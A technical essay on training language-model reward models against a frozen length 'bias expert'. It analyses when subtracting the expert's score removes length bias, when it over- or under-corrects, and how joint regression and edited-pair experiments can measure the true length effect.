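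Suppose longer responses win 65% of the time, which is 0.62 log-odds, and content doesn't predict which response wins. When the main reward is trained against a calibrated expert, it starts at its optimum of zero and stays there. If ordinary training stops halfway, the reward model has a length margin of only 0.31. Subtracting the expert's 0.62 then removes more than the model has learned and leaves −0.31, so the corrected reward gives the longer response only a 42% chance of winning.

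The order in which a network learns features may also matter. When Park and colleagues trained ordinary DPO on HH for two epochs (passes through the data), answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate peaked then. With the length term, answers grew little and the win rate rose throughout. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO learned length quickly and failed to learn more complex features. If so, subtracting a penalty at the end could remove the length preference but not supply the features the model had not learned. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it, partly because the GPT-4 judge also favours long answers.

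Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, creates a similar difference. In ordinary training it pulls s towards zero, while in training against the expert it pulls r towards zero and therefore s towards b. In the 65% example, adding a penalty of 0.05 times the squared margin makes the ordinary length margin converge to 0.43 instead of 0.62. Subtracting the expert then leaves −0.19, which gives the longer response a 45% chance of being preferred. Training against the expert still gives 50%.

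Weight decay also limits the damage from an overconfident expert. If the expert gives the longer response a 90% chance, the main reward gives it 26% after training against the expert with weight decay, compared with 15% when the expert's score is subtracted after ordinary training. Both are too low, but weight decay stops the main reward from fully compensating for the expert's error.

Limited capacity breaks the equivalence more directly. Suppose a reward model reads only the first 1,000 tokens of a response. It can't tell a 2,000-token answer from a 4,000-token one by length, so it can't learn to offset the difference in the expert's scores. Subtracting α|y| afterwards would still lower the longer answer's score by 2,000α more than the shorter one's. Large language models can probably estimate the length of ordinary answers well enough, but they may not be able to reproduce a neural expert's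 scores. The equivalence also fails when the expert scores pairs of responses and those scores can't be written as differences between individual response scores.

Even when the network has enough capacity, the training pairs do not determine every score. Two networks can fit the same choices equally well but score new answers differently, particularly answers longer than any in the data. The two procedures start from different predictions, so they may generalise differently to such answers. I know of no experiment that compares them on these answers.

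### When the network fits every pair

A large enough network can learn to score the chosen response higher in every training pair. The data are then separable, and the loss has no minimum, because larger margins always reduce it. The equivalence argument no longer applies as stated, and the expert's influence can fade.

When the combined margin is large, 1 − σ(Δr + Δb) is close to exp(−Δr − Δb), so the weight on a pair is approximately

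exp(−Δb) · exp(−Δr).

The expert now only multiplies the pair's ordinary weight by a constant, which is 0.37 for Δb = 1 and 2.7 for Δb = −1. A small change in Δr offsets either multiplier.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that a linear model's weights grow without limit when the data are separable, roughly as log t after t steps. From any starting point, their direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, which separates the data with the widest possible gap. Training against an expert that the linear model can represent amounts to changing the starting point, so it cannot affect the final direction. Subtracting the expert's score afterwards doesn't help either, because a fixed penalty becomes negligible as the margins grow. The two procedures still agree in the limit, but neither corrects the bias.

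The closest result to the bias-expert case is in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021). The paper proves that, for linear models on separable data, constants added to the logits have no effect on the final direction, while factors that multiply the logits do. Its constants differ between classes or groups, whereas Δb differs between pairs. The reasoning should carry over as long as Δb is bounded, because exp(−Δb) is then also a bounded factor.

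In experiments with neural networks, the effect of fixed weights on training examples fades in the same way. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks for 1,000 epochs to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected predictions early on, but by the end they had no clear relation to how often a network answered "dog". On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a given test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. The effect also faded when they trained BERT to recognise paraphrases. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments and reached the same conclusion.

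Letting the weights change during training, as they do under the combined loss, does not prevent this. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, for linear models and very wide networks, changing weights also give nearly the same result as ordinary training. Their proof for squared loss requires the weights to settle at positive values. The expert's multiplier, relative to plain Bradley–Terry training, settles at exp(−Δb), which is positive, but Bradley–Terry training uses the logistic loss, which needs a separate proof.

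Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, restored part of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. They object that relying on L2 regularisation makes the strength of the correction depend on a seemingly unrelated setting. Zhai and colleagues add that the regularisation has to be strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

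None of this describes a reward model after one epoch, because it is trained on each pair only once and can't memorise the label beforehand. The reward models that Zhao, Cai and colleagues tested ranked only about 66–70% of new pairs correctly, so a similar model would get about a third of its training pairs wrong just before training on them. Singhal and colleagues found that most training pairs kept margins near zero even over several epochs. At those margins, an expert's margin of 1 makes a large difference.

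Convergence to the limit is also very slow. Soudry and colleagues prove that, for almost all datasets, the distance from the final direction shrinks as 1 / log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Their result is for plain gradient descent, and they note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, commonly used for language models, can converge to other solutions. He and colleagues trained BERT against an expert for eight epochs and still got clearly different accuracy from ordinary training.

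The expert's effect is more likely to fade when a developer trains for many epochs on a small preference dataset. Training accuracy close to 100% would be a warning sign.

### Keeping the expert instead of dropping it

Robotics researchers use almost the same loss but keep the expert's score after training. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) start with a rough reward for a task, such as the negative distance between a robot's hand and an object. They freeze it and train a network on preferences between short stretches of robot behaviour. The robot then learns from the sum of the rough reward and the network's output.

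The rough reward is worth keeping here because it is useful knowledge rather than a bias. Cao and colleagues assume that the true reward is probably close to the rough one, which leads to a penalty on the size of the learned correction. In practice, they limit the correction to between −1 and 1. Like weight decay on r in the earlier example, this limit is meant to keep the sum near the frozen reward when there is no evidence from preferences.

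Keeping the frozen reward made learning faster. On a physical robot arm, a policy for picking up an object and moving it to a target succeeded in 85% of trials after 600,000 steps of simulated training, while a standard preference-learning method succeeded in none.

On a simulated button-pressing task, they also compared two ways to start from a reward learned from demonstrations, either fine-tuning it on preferences or freezing it and training a correction. Fine-tuning levelled off at 20% success, while the frozen reward with a correction reached 100%. In a linear model, the two procedures would be the same. The result suggests that they can differ greatly in a neural network. However, the correction network also received the frozen reward's value as an input and had a limited output range, so freezing the reward may not explain the whole difference.

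Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of the rough reward, so that it favoured the wrong behaviour. The robot still reached 100% success because the second network learned to compensate. This compensation helps if the developer keeps the sum, but it does harm if the developer drops the expert. Suppose longer responses win 65% of the time and a length expert wrongly predicts 35%. The combined model can still predict exactly 65%, but the main reward alone would then give the longer response a 78% chance, a stronger length bias than ordinary training would have produced.

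## The residual as evidence from content alone

Subtracting the expert's margin from the preference log-odds does not guarantee that the residual measures content. Clark and colleagues give a valid probabilistic argument that it does under certain premises, but one premise, independence given the label, fits some text-classification data much better than it fits preference data.

### The argument, adapted to pairs

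Name the two responses A and B by a coin flip. Divide everything there is to know about the pair into the cue, say the difference in length, and the rest, which includes the prompt and all other properties of the two responses. The argument needs four premises:

- The cue and the rest together contain all the information in the pair.
- Once we know which response people chose, the cue and the rest are independent, so learning one tells us nothing more about the other.
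- The expert gives the true probability of the choice given the cue, so it has to be calibrated.
- Before we look at the pair, A and B are equally likely to be the chosen response.

Write odds(A) for the probability that people chose A divided by the probability that they chose B. Bayes' rule gives

odds(A | cue, rest) = odds(A | rest) · P(cue | A chosen, rest) / P(cue | B chosen, rest).

By independence, the rest makes no difference to the last ratio, which becomes P(cue | A chosen) / P(cue | B chosen). A second use of Bayes' rule turns this into odds(A | cue) / odds(A). In log-odds,

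logit P(A | cue, rest) = logit P(A | rest) + logit P(A | cue) − logit P(A).

The left-hand side is the full preference log-odds. On the right, the middle term is the expert's margin, and the last term is zero because A and B are equally likely. The main reward converges to the full log-odds minus the expert's margin, which equals logit P(A | rest), the log-odds of the choice given everything except the cue.

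Clark and colleagues take this indirect route because a developer usually cannot remove the bias from the input. For example, every text has a length.

They also drop the term for how common each label is, because the labels in MNLI are about equally common and because in visual question answering they want to remove the effect of common answers anyway. For preference pairs, the coin flip makes the term exactly zero. The developer does not have to flip the coin, because swapping the names reverses every margin and leaves the loss unchanged. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) do shuffle the order in *RRM*, because their model reads both responses at once and could learn to favour a position.

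Renaming the responses does not remove position bias from the labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that people might systematically favor the response on the left, an effect that depends on neither length nor content.

### World A

Suppose in world A people choose the longer response in 65% of pairs and the response with better content in 80%, and these two properties are independent among chosen responses. Of 1,000 chosen responses, 520 are longer and better, 130 are longer but worse, 280 are shorter but better, and 70 are shorter and worse. The table sorts the same pairs by whether the better response is also the longer one.

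| Type of pair | Pairs per 1,000 | People chose the better response | Log-odds for the better response | Expert's margin for it | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 590 | 520 (88%) | 2.005 | 0.619 | 1.386 |
| Shorter response is better | 410 | 280 (68%) | 0.767 | −0.619 | 1.386 |

The full log-odds are 1.386 for content plus or minus 0.619 for length. The expert accounts for all of the length term, so the residual in both rows is 1.386, the log-odds of 80%. Someone who could judge the content of the two responses but did not know their lengths should predict that people chose the better one 80% of the time, which is what the main reward predicts. The next section covers the separate question of what annotators would do if they ignored length.

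In world A, the longer response is also the better one in 59% of pairs. This follows from the other figures (0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20). Length and quality are both associated with being chosen and are otherwise unrelated, so they occur together more often than chance. A reward that measures only content will therefore still favour the longer response in 59% of pairs. A developer who mistook this for leftover length bias and forced the reward to be uncorrelated with length would discard evidence about content.

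### Whether the label or the text came first

The independence premise is fairly reasonable for natural language inference because of how the data was collected. He and colleagues describe how crowd workers received a sentence and wrote a new one to fit each of the three labels, so the label existed before the text. A worker asked for a contradiction may add "not" out of habit, and also has to write something that conflicts with the first sentence. If the habit and the meaning each depend only on the requested label, they are independent given that label. He and colleagues make the same assumption, and they describe the part of the input that is not bias as an effect of the label.

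Even there, the premise holds only approximately. A worker who writes a contradiction by adding "not" may leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, so the presence of "not" is evidence about the other words. Clark and colleagues expect the premise to be too strong in many cases.

In preference data, the order is usually reversed, because annotators read two finished responses and then choose. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) propose in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* that whichever of the text and the label came first is typically the cause, provided people produced the other from it. The direction can therefore differ within the same task. If writers state their intent and then write, the intent causes the text, but if other people read the text and annotate its intent, the text causes the label.

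In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) discuss "helpful" votes on product reviews, which are a close parallel to preference labels. They treat the text as the cause of the votes, because readers vote on what they have read. For MNLI, they treat the label as the cause of the text, because annotators wrote text to fit a label.

Some preference data resemble MNLI in that the label is chosen before the text is written. For example, a developer may pair a correct solution with a deliberately incorrect one. The independence premise is more plausible for such pairs than for human choices between two ordinary answers.

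### Why two causes of a choice become dependent

Suppose annotators tend to favour longer answers, but one annotator chose the shorter of two. Length counted against this answer, so something else probably counted strongly in its favour. If the annotator had chosen the longer answer, we would have less reason to think that its content was good. Once we know the choice, we can infer something about content from length, even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

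A variable with two causes is called a collider, and fixing its value generally makes its causes dependent. Liu and colleagues draw a causal graph of preference data in which the label can be a collider, because a quality signal and an artefact such as length or bold type may both affect which response people choose. The quality signal depends on both the prompt and the responses, while the artefact depends only on the responses.

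The earlier example with local regression shows the size of the effect. In that example, length adds 0.5 log-odds, content adds or subtracts 2 equally often, and the two are unrelated across all pairs. When people chose the longer response, it had the better content 84% of the time. When they chose the shorter one, it had the better content 92% of the time.

Neither the independence premise nor its conclusion holds. A calibrated expert leaves a length term of 0.29 in the main reward, so the main reward's margin for the better response is 2.29 when that response is longer and 1.71 when it is shorter. Someone who saw only the content should use a margin of 1.91 in both cases.

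Veitch and colleagues show how the causal direction constrains a predictor whose output would stay the same if only the cue changed. If the label came first, the output must be independent of the cue given the label, as in Clark and colleagues' premise. If the text came first, the output must usually be independent of the cue outright. These conditions generally conflict. In world A, content satisfies the first condition but not the second, because the better response is longer in 59% of pairs.

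Veitch and colleagues also identify an exception in which the text came before the label but independence given the label still holds. Suppose length and content are unrelated and annotators ignore length, but whoever assembles the dataset discards many pairs in which the shorter response won, perhaps because those choices look careless. Length then predicts the label, but length and content are still independent given the label. A calibrated expert would remove exactly the pattern that the filtering created. The usual explanation of length bias, however, is that annotators themselves respond to length.

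### What causal work on reward models assumes instead

Recent work on reward models mostly adopts outright independence. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) draws a direct arrow from the cue to the preference label and concludes that an unbiased reward must be independent of the cue. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) assumes that artefacts are independent of the prompt and of the intention behind it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum et al., 2025) defines the bias-free part of a response as everything independent of a measured cue such as length. By that definition, content itself would count as biased in world A.

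Requiring outright independence can therefore discard too much information. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their analysis, and say it affects their method when the cue and the content have a common cause. A capable language model that writes both longer and better answers would be such a cause.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested both conditions by adding penalties to ordinary reward training. One penalty discouraged any dependence between the reward model's output and the cue. The other discouraged it separately within the chosen and the rejected responses, which is closer to independence given the label. Neither method uses a bias expert, but comparing them shows which condition suits which data.

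In one experiment, the researchers put the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response with 80% probability, and otherwise at the start of the rejected one. Because they placed the phrase according to the label alone, it was independent of the rest of the response given the label. They then trained language models against each reward and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With the ordinary reward, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 93% of prompts. The overall penalty reduced this to 63%, and the separate penalties to 20%.

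Another experiment used HH-RLHF pairs that mention demographic groups, where annotators chose between existing responses. This time the overall penalty did better than the separate penalties. The average discrimination score (lower is better) was 0.121 with the ordinary reward, 0.084 with the separate penalties and 0.058 with the overall penalty.

Both results fit Veitch and colleagues' analysis, but they are weak evidence for it, because the two experiments differ in much more than causal direction, and the two penalties scored the same on questions that stated a person's race, gender or age explicitly. Veitch and colleagues' own experiments are a cleaner test. The overall penalty made a text classifier more robust to changes in the spurious association on helpfulness votes, while the separate penalties did so on MNLI.

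### Independence without the causal story

Defenders of Clark and colleagues' argument can reply that its premise concerns only frequencies, which may satisfy it whether the preference or the responses came first. Human choices could produce world A. Suppose annotators read two finished responses and add 0.619 log-odds for the longer one and 1.386 for the one with better content. If the longer response has better content in 59% of pairs, their choices reproduce world A exactly, because this correlation cancels the dependence between length and content that conditioning on the choice creates.

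The reply is correct, but the cancellation works only if length and quality are correlated to the right degree. If the same annotators saw pairs in which the longer response was better 70% of the time, they would choose the longer one in 71% of pairs. A calibrated expert would then have a margin of 0.91, because length would also stand in for content. Subtracting that from the annotators' 0.62 leaves −0.29, so the main reward would penalise length.

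*Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) describes this kind of double counting, in which multiplying two models' probabilities gives too much weight to information that both can use. Its method therefore trains the two models to be independent given the label rather than assuming they will be. With a length expert, this constraint would change the main reward but not the responses, so if good content and length remain associated given the choice, it would also remove some of the content signal.

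There is no general reason to expect the right amount of overlap. The amount depends on which models wrote the responses and how the developer paired them. Properties of responses are also often correlated for other reasons. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete answers are rarely succinct, and they found a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following ratings in UltraFeedback.

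They also show that such correlations make learning harder even when the data could in principle separate two properties. They generated preference labels from a formula that gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness, then trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models without showing them the ratings. Accuracy on test pairs with negatively correlated ratings was 64.5% when the ratings in the training data were uncorrelated and 59.7% when their correlation was 0.6. A length expert has the same problem with length and completeness, since pairs that separate the two may be scarce.

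The prompt is part of the rest, so the premise also fails when length and the prompt are dependent given the choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics and prefer detailed, technical answers. If other users care less about detail, a specialised prompt makes it more likely that the chosen answer was the longer one. A length expert that ignores the prompt then makes the same kind of error as in the earlier example of open-ended and factual requests.

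### Checking the premise with content ratings

A developer can test the premise with content ratings collected separately from the choices. They divide the pairs by whether people chose the longer or the shorter response, then find the share of each group in which the chosen response has the higher content rating. If independence holds, the two shares are equal. The table gives the shares for the three examples in this section.

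| Example | Chosen response is better, if people chose the longer one | Chosen response is better, if people chose the shorter one | Length term left in the main reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Length and content unrelated before the choice | 84% | 92% | +0.29 |
| Longer response is better in 70% of pairs | 87% | 71% | −0.29 |

In these examples, the direction of the gap shows whether the main reward will still favour length or penalise it. With a thousand pairs and accurate ratings, the eight-point gap in the second row would be about four standard errors, so the test doesn't need much data. The test, like the calibration check, is worth repeating by length difference and prompt type.

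Some datasets already contain much of what the test needs. *HelpSteer2* (2024) rates correctness and verbosity separately, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) adds preferences with written justifications, which can show whether annotators mentioned length. Under the *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) guidelines, annotators judge verbosity against what the prompt calls for. An answer counts as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or useful detail, and a wrong answer can be succinct.

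Content ratings that length has not influenced are hard to get. In *HelpSteer2*, ratings of correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at 0.94. Annotators may have based helpfulness almost entirely on correctness, or they may have given both ratings from one general impression. In the second case, a long answer that looked impressive would also get a high correctness rating, and the test would attribute the effect of length to content. It would be safer to use correctness ratings from a separate group of annotators who check the facts against a source.

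The same dataset suggests that the premise will sometimes matter little, because response length correlates at only 0.08 with helpfulness. That figure compares responses across prompts, but if length predicts choices within pairs just as poorly, a calibrated expert will have small margins and subtract very little.

A single rating also covers only part of "the rest". Unequal shares would be good evidence against the premise, but equal shares for correctness would not show that length is independent of tone or relevance given the choice.

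Independence also would not prove that the main reward stays the same when someone changes a response's length. Veitch and colleagues describe their independence conditions as necessary but not sufficient for that. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that such conditions put no limit on how much a predictor's output can change when the cue changes. To find out whether padding an answer raises its score, a developer has to pad some answers and measure the change.

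## The residual as the annotator's judgement with the bias removed

People who call length a bias usually mean that annotators care about the content of an answer but its length also sways their choices. A good correction would recover the choice the same annotator would have made if length had no effect. Training against a bias expert does this only if the expert's margin equals the effect of length itself. An expert fitted to preference data measures how well length predicts choices, which can be more or less than that effect.

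To see why, write the annotators' log-odds on a pair as a sum of two terms:

logit(p) = Δu + Δa,

where Δu is what the difference in content contributes and Δa is what the difference in length adds by itself. The main reward converges to logit(p) − Δb, so

Δr = Δu + (Δa − Δb).

If Δb equals Δa, the main reward's margin is exactly the content term. This holds however length and content are related in the dataset, so it doesn't require Clark and colleagues' assumption that the two are independent given the choice. But the developer now has to know Δa, and can't get it by calibrating the expert.

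Adding the two terms is also an assumption. Annotators may consider length only when they can't decide on content, in which case length has no single effect to subtract. Expert judgement may also not split neatly into parts. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged model-written legal work at three intended levels of quality, both by scoring it against a list of criteria and by comparing outputs in pairs. The pairwise choices recovered the intended order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for the scores. This is only weak evidence that choices depend on more than a sum of named qualities, because the lists may have missed the differences between the outputs.

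### World B: annotators ignore length

Suppose that in world B annotators ignore length. They choose the response with better content 80% of the time, as in world A, and the longer response has the better content in 75% of pairs. They then choose the longer response in 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65% of pairs, so a calibrated length expert gives the longer response a margin of 0.619.

| Type of pair | Pairs per 1,000 | Log-odds for the better response | Expert's margin for it | Residual |
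|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 750 | 1.386 | 0.619 | 0.767 |
| Shorter response is better | 250 | 1.386 | −0.619 | 2.005 |

Annotators choose the better response 80% of the time in both rows. The main reward alone gives the better response a 68% probability of being preferred when it is longer and 88% when it is shorter. This reward adds 1.386 to the margin for better content and subtracts 0.619 for greater length. Between two responses with equally good content, it therefore gives the shorter one a 65% probability, whereas the annotators would have been indifferent. Training introduced a length bias that the annotators did not have.

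Calibration can fix the over-correction caused by an overconfident expert, but here the expert is already calibrated. Its estimate of the preference for length includes a preference for good content, because longer responses usually have better content.

The mistake cannot be detected from the expert's own data. A length-only expert is fitted to length differences and choices, and the longer response wins 65% of the time in both world A and world B. More pairs would only make the estimate of 0.619 more precise. Data on content would distinguish the two worlds, because people in world A choose the better response more often when it is also the longer one, while in world B its length makes no difference. But the expert is already frozen by the time the main reward is fitted to content.

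A test on pairs of equal length would not catch the error either. The expert's margin on such pairs is zero, so the main reward correctly ranks them by content. The length penalty appears only when lengths differ, as they will when a language model trains against the reward and can vary how much it writes. The model would then learn to leave out useful material whenever the penalty outweighs the material's value to the annotators.

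Huang and colleagues' local regression, which corrects a reward model after training, has the same weakness. In world B, the true margin favours the longer response by 0.693 on average, and local regression would subtract all of it, slightly more than the expert does.

Something like this over-correction appeared when *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* applied local regression to FsfairX, an open reward model, and tested it on RM-Bench. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on Easy pairs, where the correct answer has the richer style, and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on Hard pairs, where it has the plainer one. A reward for content alone would do about equally well on both, but the corrected model was about 20 points better on Hard pairs. The paper suggests that such methods penalise longer responses more than necessary. With a second reward model, the same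 correction brought the two accuracies to 69.5% and 67.0%, so overshooting is not inevitable. The results don't show whether the overshoot happened because longer answers had better content or because the fitted curve was wrong for some other reason.

### World C: length has a real effect

A length-only expert can also underestimate the length bias. Suppose that in world C, length adds 0.405 to the log-odds of choosing the longer response, so people choose it 60% of the time when content is equal. As before, content adds 1.386 to the log-odds of choosing the better response, and length and content are unrelated across pairs.

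| Content | Longer response wins if length had no effect | Longer response wins with the length effect |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, for comparison | 50% | 60% |
| Longer response is better | 80% | 85.7% |
| Shorter response is better | 20% | 27.3% |

World C contains the last two kinds of pair in equal numbers, so people choose the longer response 56.5% of the time. A calibrated expert therefore has a margin of 0.261, the log-odds of that rate. Training subtracts this margin from an effect of 0.405, leaving 0.144, so the main reward still favours the longer response by 54% to 46% when content is equal.

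The shortfall comes from averaging, not from confounding between length and content. Adding 0.405 to the log-odds moves a close decision by ten percentage points, but only by six or seven when content has already made one response the likely winner. The expert has no information about which pairs content had nearly settled, so it fits the average shift of 6.5 points, and moving an even decision that far takes only 0.261. Statisticians call this the non-collapsibility of the odds ratio. The effect within every group can be larger than the effect in the groups combined, even when the groups are perfectly balanced.

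The shortfall grows as annotators get better at judging content. If they chose the better response 95% of the time and length still added 0.405, the expert would estimate only about 0.08, and training would leave most of the length effect in place. The same shortfall is why a calibrated expert estimated only 0.21 in the earlier example where length added 0.5. Local regression avoids it by averaging scores instead of probabilities.

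In practice, both errors are likely to occur, and they have opposite effects. The next table uses world C's annotators but varies how often the longer response has the better content.

| Longer response is better in | People choose the longer response | Expert's margin | Length term left in the main reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 56.5% | 0.261 | +0.144 |
| 56% of pairs | 60.0% | 0.405 | 0 |
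| 65% of pairs | 65.3% | 0.630 | −0.225 |
| 75% of pairs | 71.1% | 0.900 | −0.495 |

The errors cancel when the longer response is better in 56% of pairs. At that rate, length and content are also independent given the choice. The errors cancel by the same kind of coincidence in World A, where the length effect is larger. Above 56%, the expert over-corrects. Capable models often write longer answers because they have more to say, so over-correction seems the more likely error, though this depends on the dataset.

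Published figures on how often longer answers win don't show how much of that preference is length bias. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. This could happen without any length bias if users picked the better content 80% of the time and longer answers had better content in about 62% of comparisons. It could also happen if length and content were unrelated and there were a length effect of about 0.44. A developer should subtract nothing in the first case and 0.44 in the second, but an expert fitted to length alone would subtract 0.29 in both.

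### Fitting length and quality together

One remedy is to add quality to the regression alongside length. Suppose a reliable rating shows which response in each pair has the better content. Let c be the effect of better content and l the effect of greater length. The better response's log-odds of being preferred are c + l when it is longer and c − l when it is shorter. In world B both are 1.386, so c is 1.386 and l is zero. In world C they are 1.792 and 0.981, so c is 1.386 and l is 0.405. The regression recovers the weights the annotators gave to content and length, and the developer can freeze l as the expert.

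The rating has to be very accurate, however. Suppose that in world B it identifies the better response in only 80% of pairs, with errors unrelated to length. Annotators ignore length in this world, but the joint fit still gives it an effect of 0.47 because length carries information about content that the rating missed. A rating of that accuracy removes less than a quarter of the original error of 0.619.

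Chatbot Arena's operators use a joint fit to adjust their rankings for style. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) starts with an ordinary Bradley–Terry regression, which gives each chatbot one strength, and adds terms for differences in length and in Markdown headers, bold text and lists. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249 on a standardised scale, against 0.031 for lists. When the regression left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent effect of lists was shared with length. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from joint sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth to fourth.

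This fit has a unique solution because one strength per chatbot cannot reproduce the length of each answer. For the same reason, the strengths are a poor control for quality. If a chatbot's longer answers are better than its own shorter ones, its single strength can't capture the difference, so the length coefficient absorbs it, as in world B. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and proposes randomised trials to deal with it. Its example is a reasoning question, where a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which later adjusted the same project's rankings for emotional tone, similarly warns that a positive tone might go along with better answers.

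Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask the counterfactual question of how often a chatbot's answers would win if they were as long as the baseline's. They treat length as a mediator, a step on the path from the choice of chatbot to the judge's verdict, and use a regression to remove the part of the chatbot's effect that passes through length. The judge is GPT-4, so the result describes a language model's preferences, not a human annotator's.

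They checked the result by telling chatbots to be brief or detailed. Depending on the instruction, GPT-4's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, so the adjustment removed most of the variation. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, because answers that have to be brief sometimes omit things.

Dubois and colleagues also show how a joint fit can fail. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly every bad answer was now very short, so the data couldn't determine whether the losses were due to the chatbot or to length. The regression attributed them to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% before the adjustment to 25.9% after it. Adding a weak penalty on the length coefficient, so that the regression attributes losses to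 the chatbot first, reduced the adjusted win rate to 12.2%.

A regression cannot separate the effect of length from that of another feature if length never varies independently of it. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* estimates reward models' preferences at equal length by regressing their choices on the length difference and taking the prediction at zero. On its test of pleasant and unpleasant scenarios, accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of the raw accuracy. The method could not work on a set of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, because changing the pronoun alters length by the same amount every time.

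A joint fit therefore needs some pairs in which the longer response is not the better one, and a quality term that cannot represent length. A reward model does not meet the second requirement, because it reads the whole response and can represent length as easily as the length term can. Training both together brings back the ambiguity that freezing the expert was meant to remove. This can be avoided by estimating the length effect beforehand, in a small regression that includes quality ratings, and then freezing it. Training the main reward then cannot change the estimate, but the estimate still carries any error from quality differences the ratings missed.

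### Whether length is a bias at all

Subtracting Δa requires deciding that people ought not to care about length. A developer cannot derive that decision from the preference data, even with an exact estimate of Δa. LMSYS concedes that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

Length is sometimes part of what the user wants. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, object to methods that force quality and length to be unrelated, since a prompt may ask for a particular length. If a prompt asks for 150 words or fewer, a response must meet that limit to succeed, but an expert that receives only the response adds the same margin as it would for any other prompt.

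Their experiments suggest that ordinary reward models learn the wrong relation to length. The models they trained tended to favour long answers, and in most cases kept the same preference when the researchers replaced the prompt with an unrelated one. When a prompt stated a word limit and only one of two otherwise suitable answers kept to it, the models picked that answer about half the time, no better than chance.

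Cai and colleagues respond by comparing prompts instead of responses. They take one response and pair its original prompt with a version that adds a length limit the response breaks. The reward model has to score the response higher under the original prompt. In other pairs, the response meets the added limit, and the model has to score it higher with the limit. Because the response is the same on both sides, a length expert that ignores the prompt would have a margin of zero and would not affect the comparison. This training teaches the reward model when length matters, which subtracting an expert's margin cannot do.

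Completeness is harder to classify than a word limit. Zhao and colleagues observe that people usually rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one. Most people would call choosing the thorough answer for its evidence a judgement of content, even though the evidence made the answer long. An annotator might also choose an answer that explains the same step twice. The repetition may be padding, or it may help a reader who missed the point the first time. Whether Δa includes the value of that repetition depends on how the developer defines content.

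Comparing answers at equal length still requires a choice about what to compare. Cutting a complete answer to the length of an incomplete one removes some of the content that made it better. Dubois and colleagues describe equal length as a simplifying assumption about what the evaluator wants to compare. That assumption suits a benchmark that chatbots could otherwise win by writing more, but it is less clearly right for a user choosing between a full answer and a partial one.

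### Edited pairs as a test

Once the developer has defined what counts as content, experiments can measure the two terms directly using edited pairs. Some edits change only the length, for example by adding filler, and others change only the content, for example by replacing a correct fact with a wrong one of the same length. If the edits change nothing else and people judge the pairs, the three worlds would give the following results.

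| World | Longer response wins in ordinary pairs | Longer response wins when only length differs | Better response wins when only content differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if annotators add a length term | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| B | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| C | 56.5% | 60% | 80% |

Unlike ordinary pairs, pairs with fixed content can distinguish world A from world B. Two hundred human judgements would be enough, since the gap of 15 points is about four standard errors. Detecting that ordinary pairs understate the length effect in world C would take about 800 judgements, and the gap would then be only two standard errors.

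The middle column also gives the margin that the expert needs under this reading, which is zero in world B and 0.405 in world C. Neither expert would pass a calibration check on ordinary pairs. In world B, the expert would predict that people choose the longer response 50% of the time, when they actually choose it 65% of the time. In world C, it would predict 60%, when the actual rate is 56.5%. A developer who wants the annotator's judgement without the length bias may therefore have to accept an expert that looks miscalibrated.

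If annotators use length mainly to break ties, pairs with identical content will overstate how much length matters in other pairs. Pairs that differ in both quality and length can test for this. If the quality and length terms simply add, people in world C should choose the better response 86% of the time when it is longer and 73% when it is shorter. If the two rates were nearly equal, even though the padded response wins 60% of the time when content is identical, the terms would not simply add.

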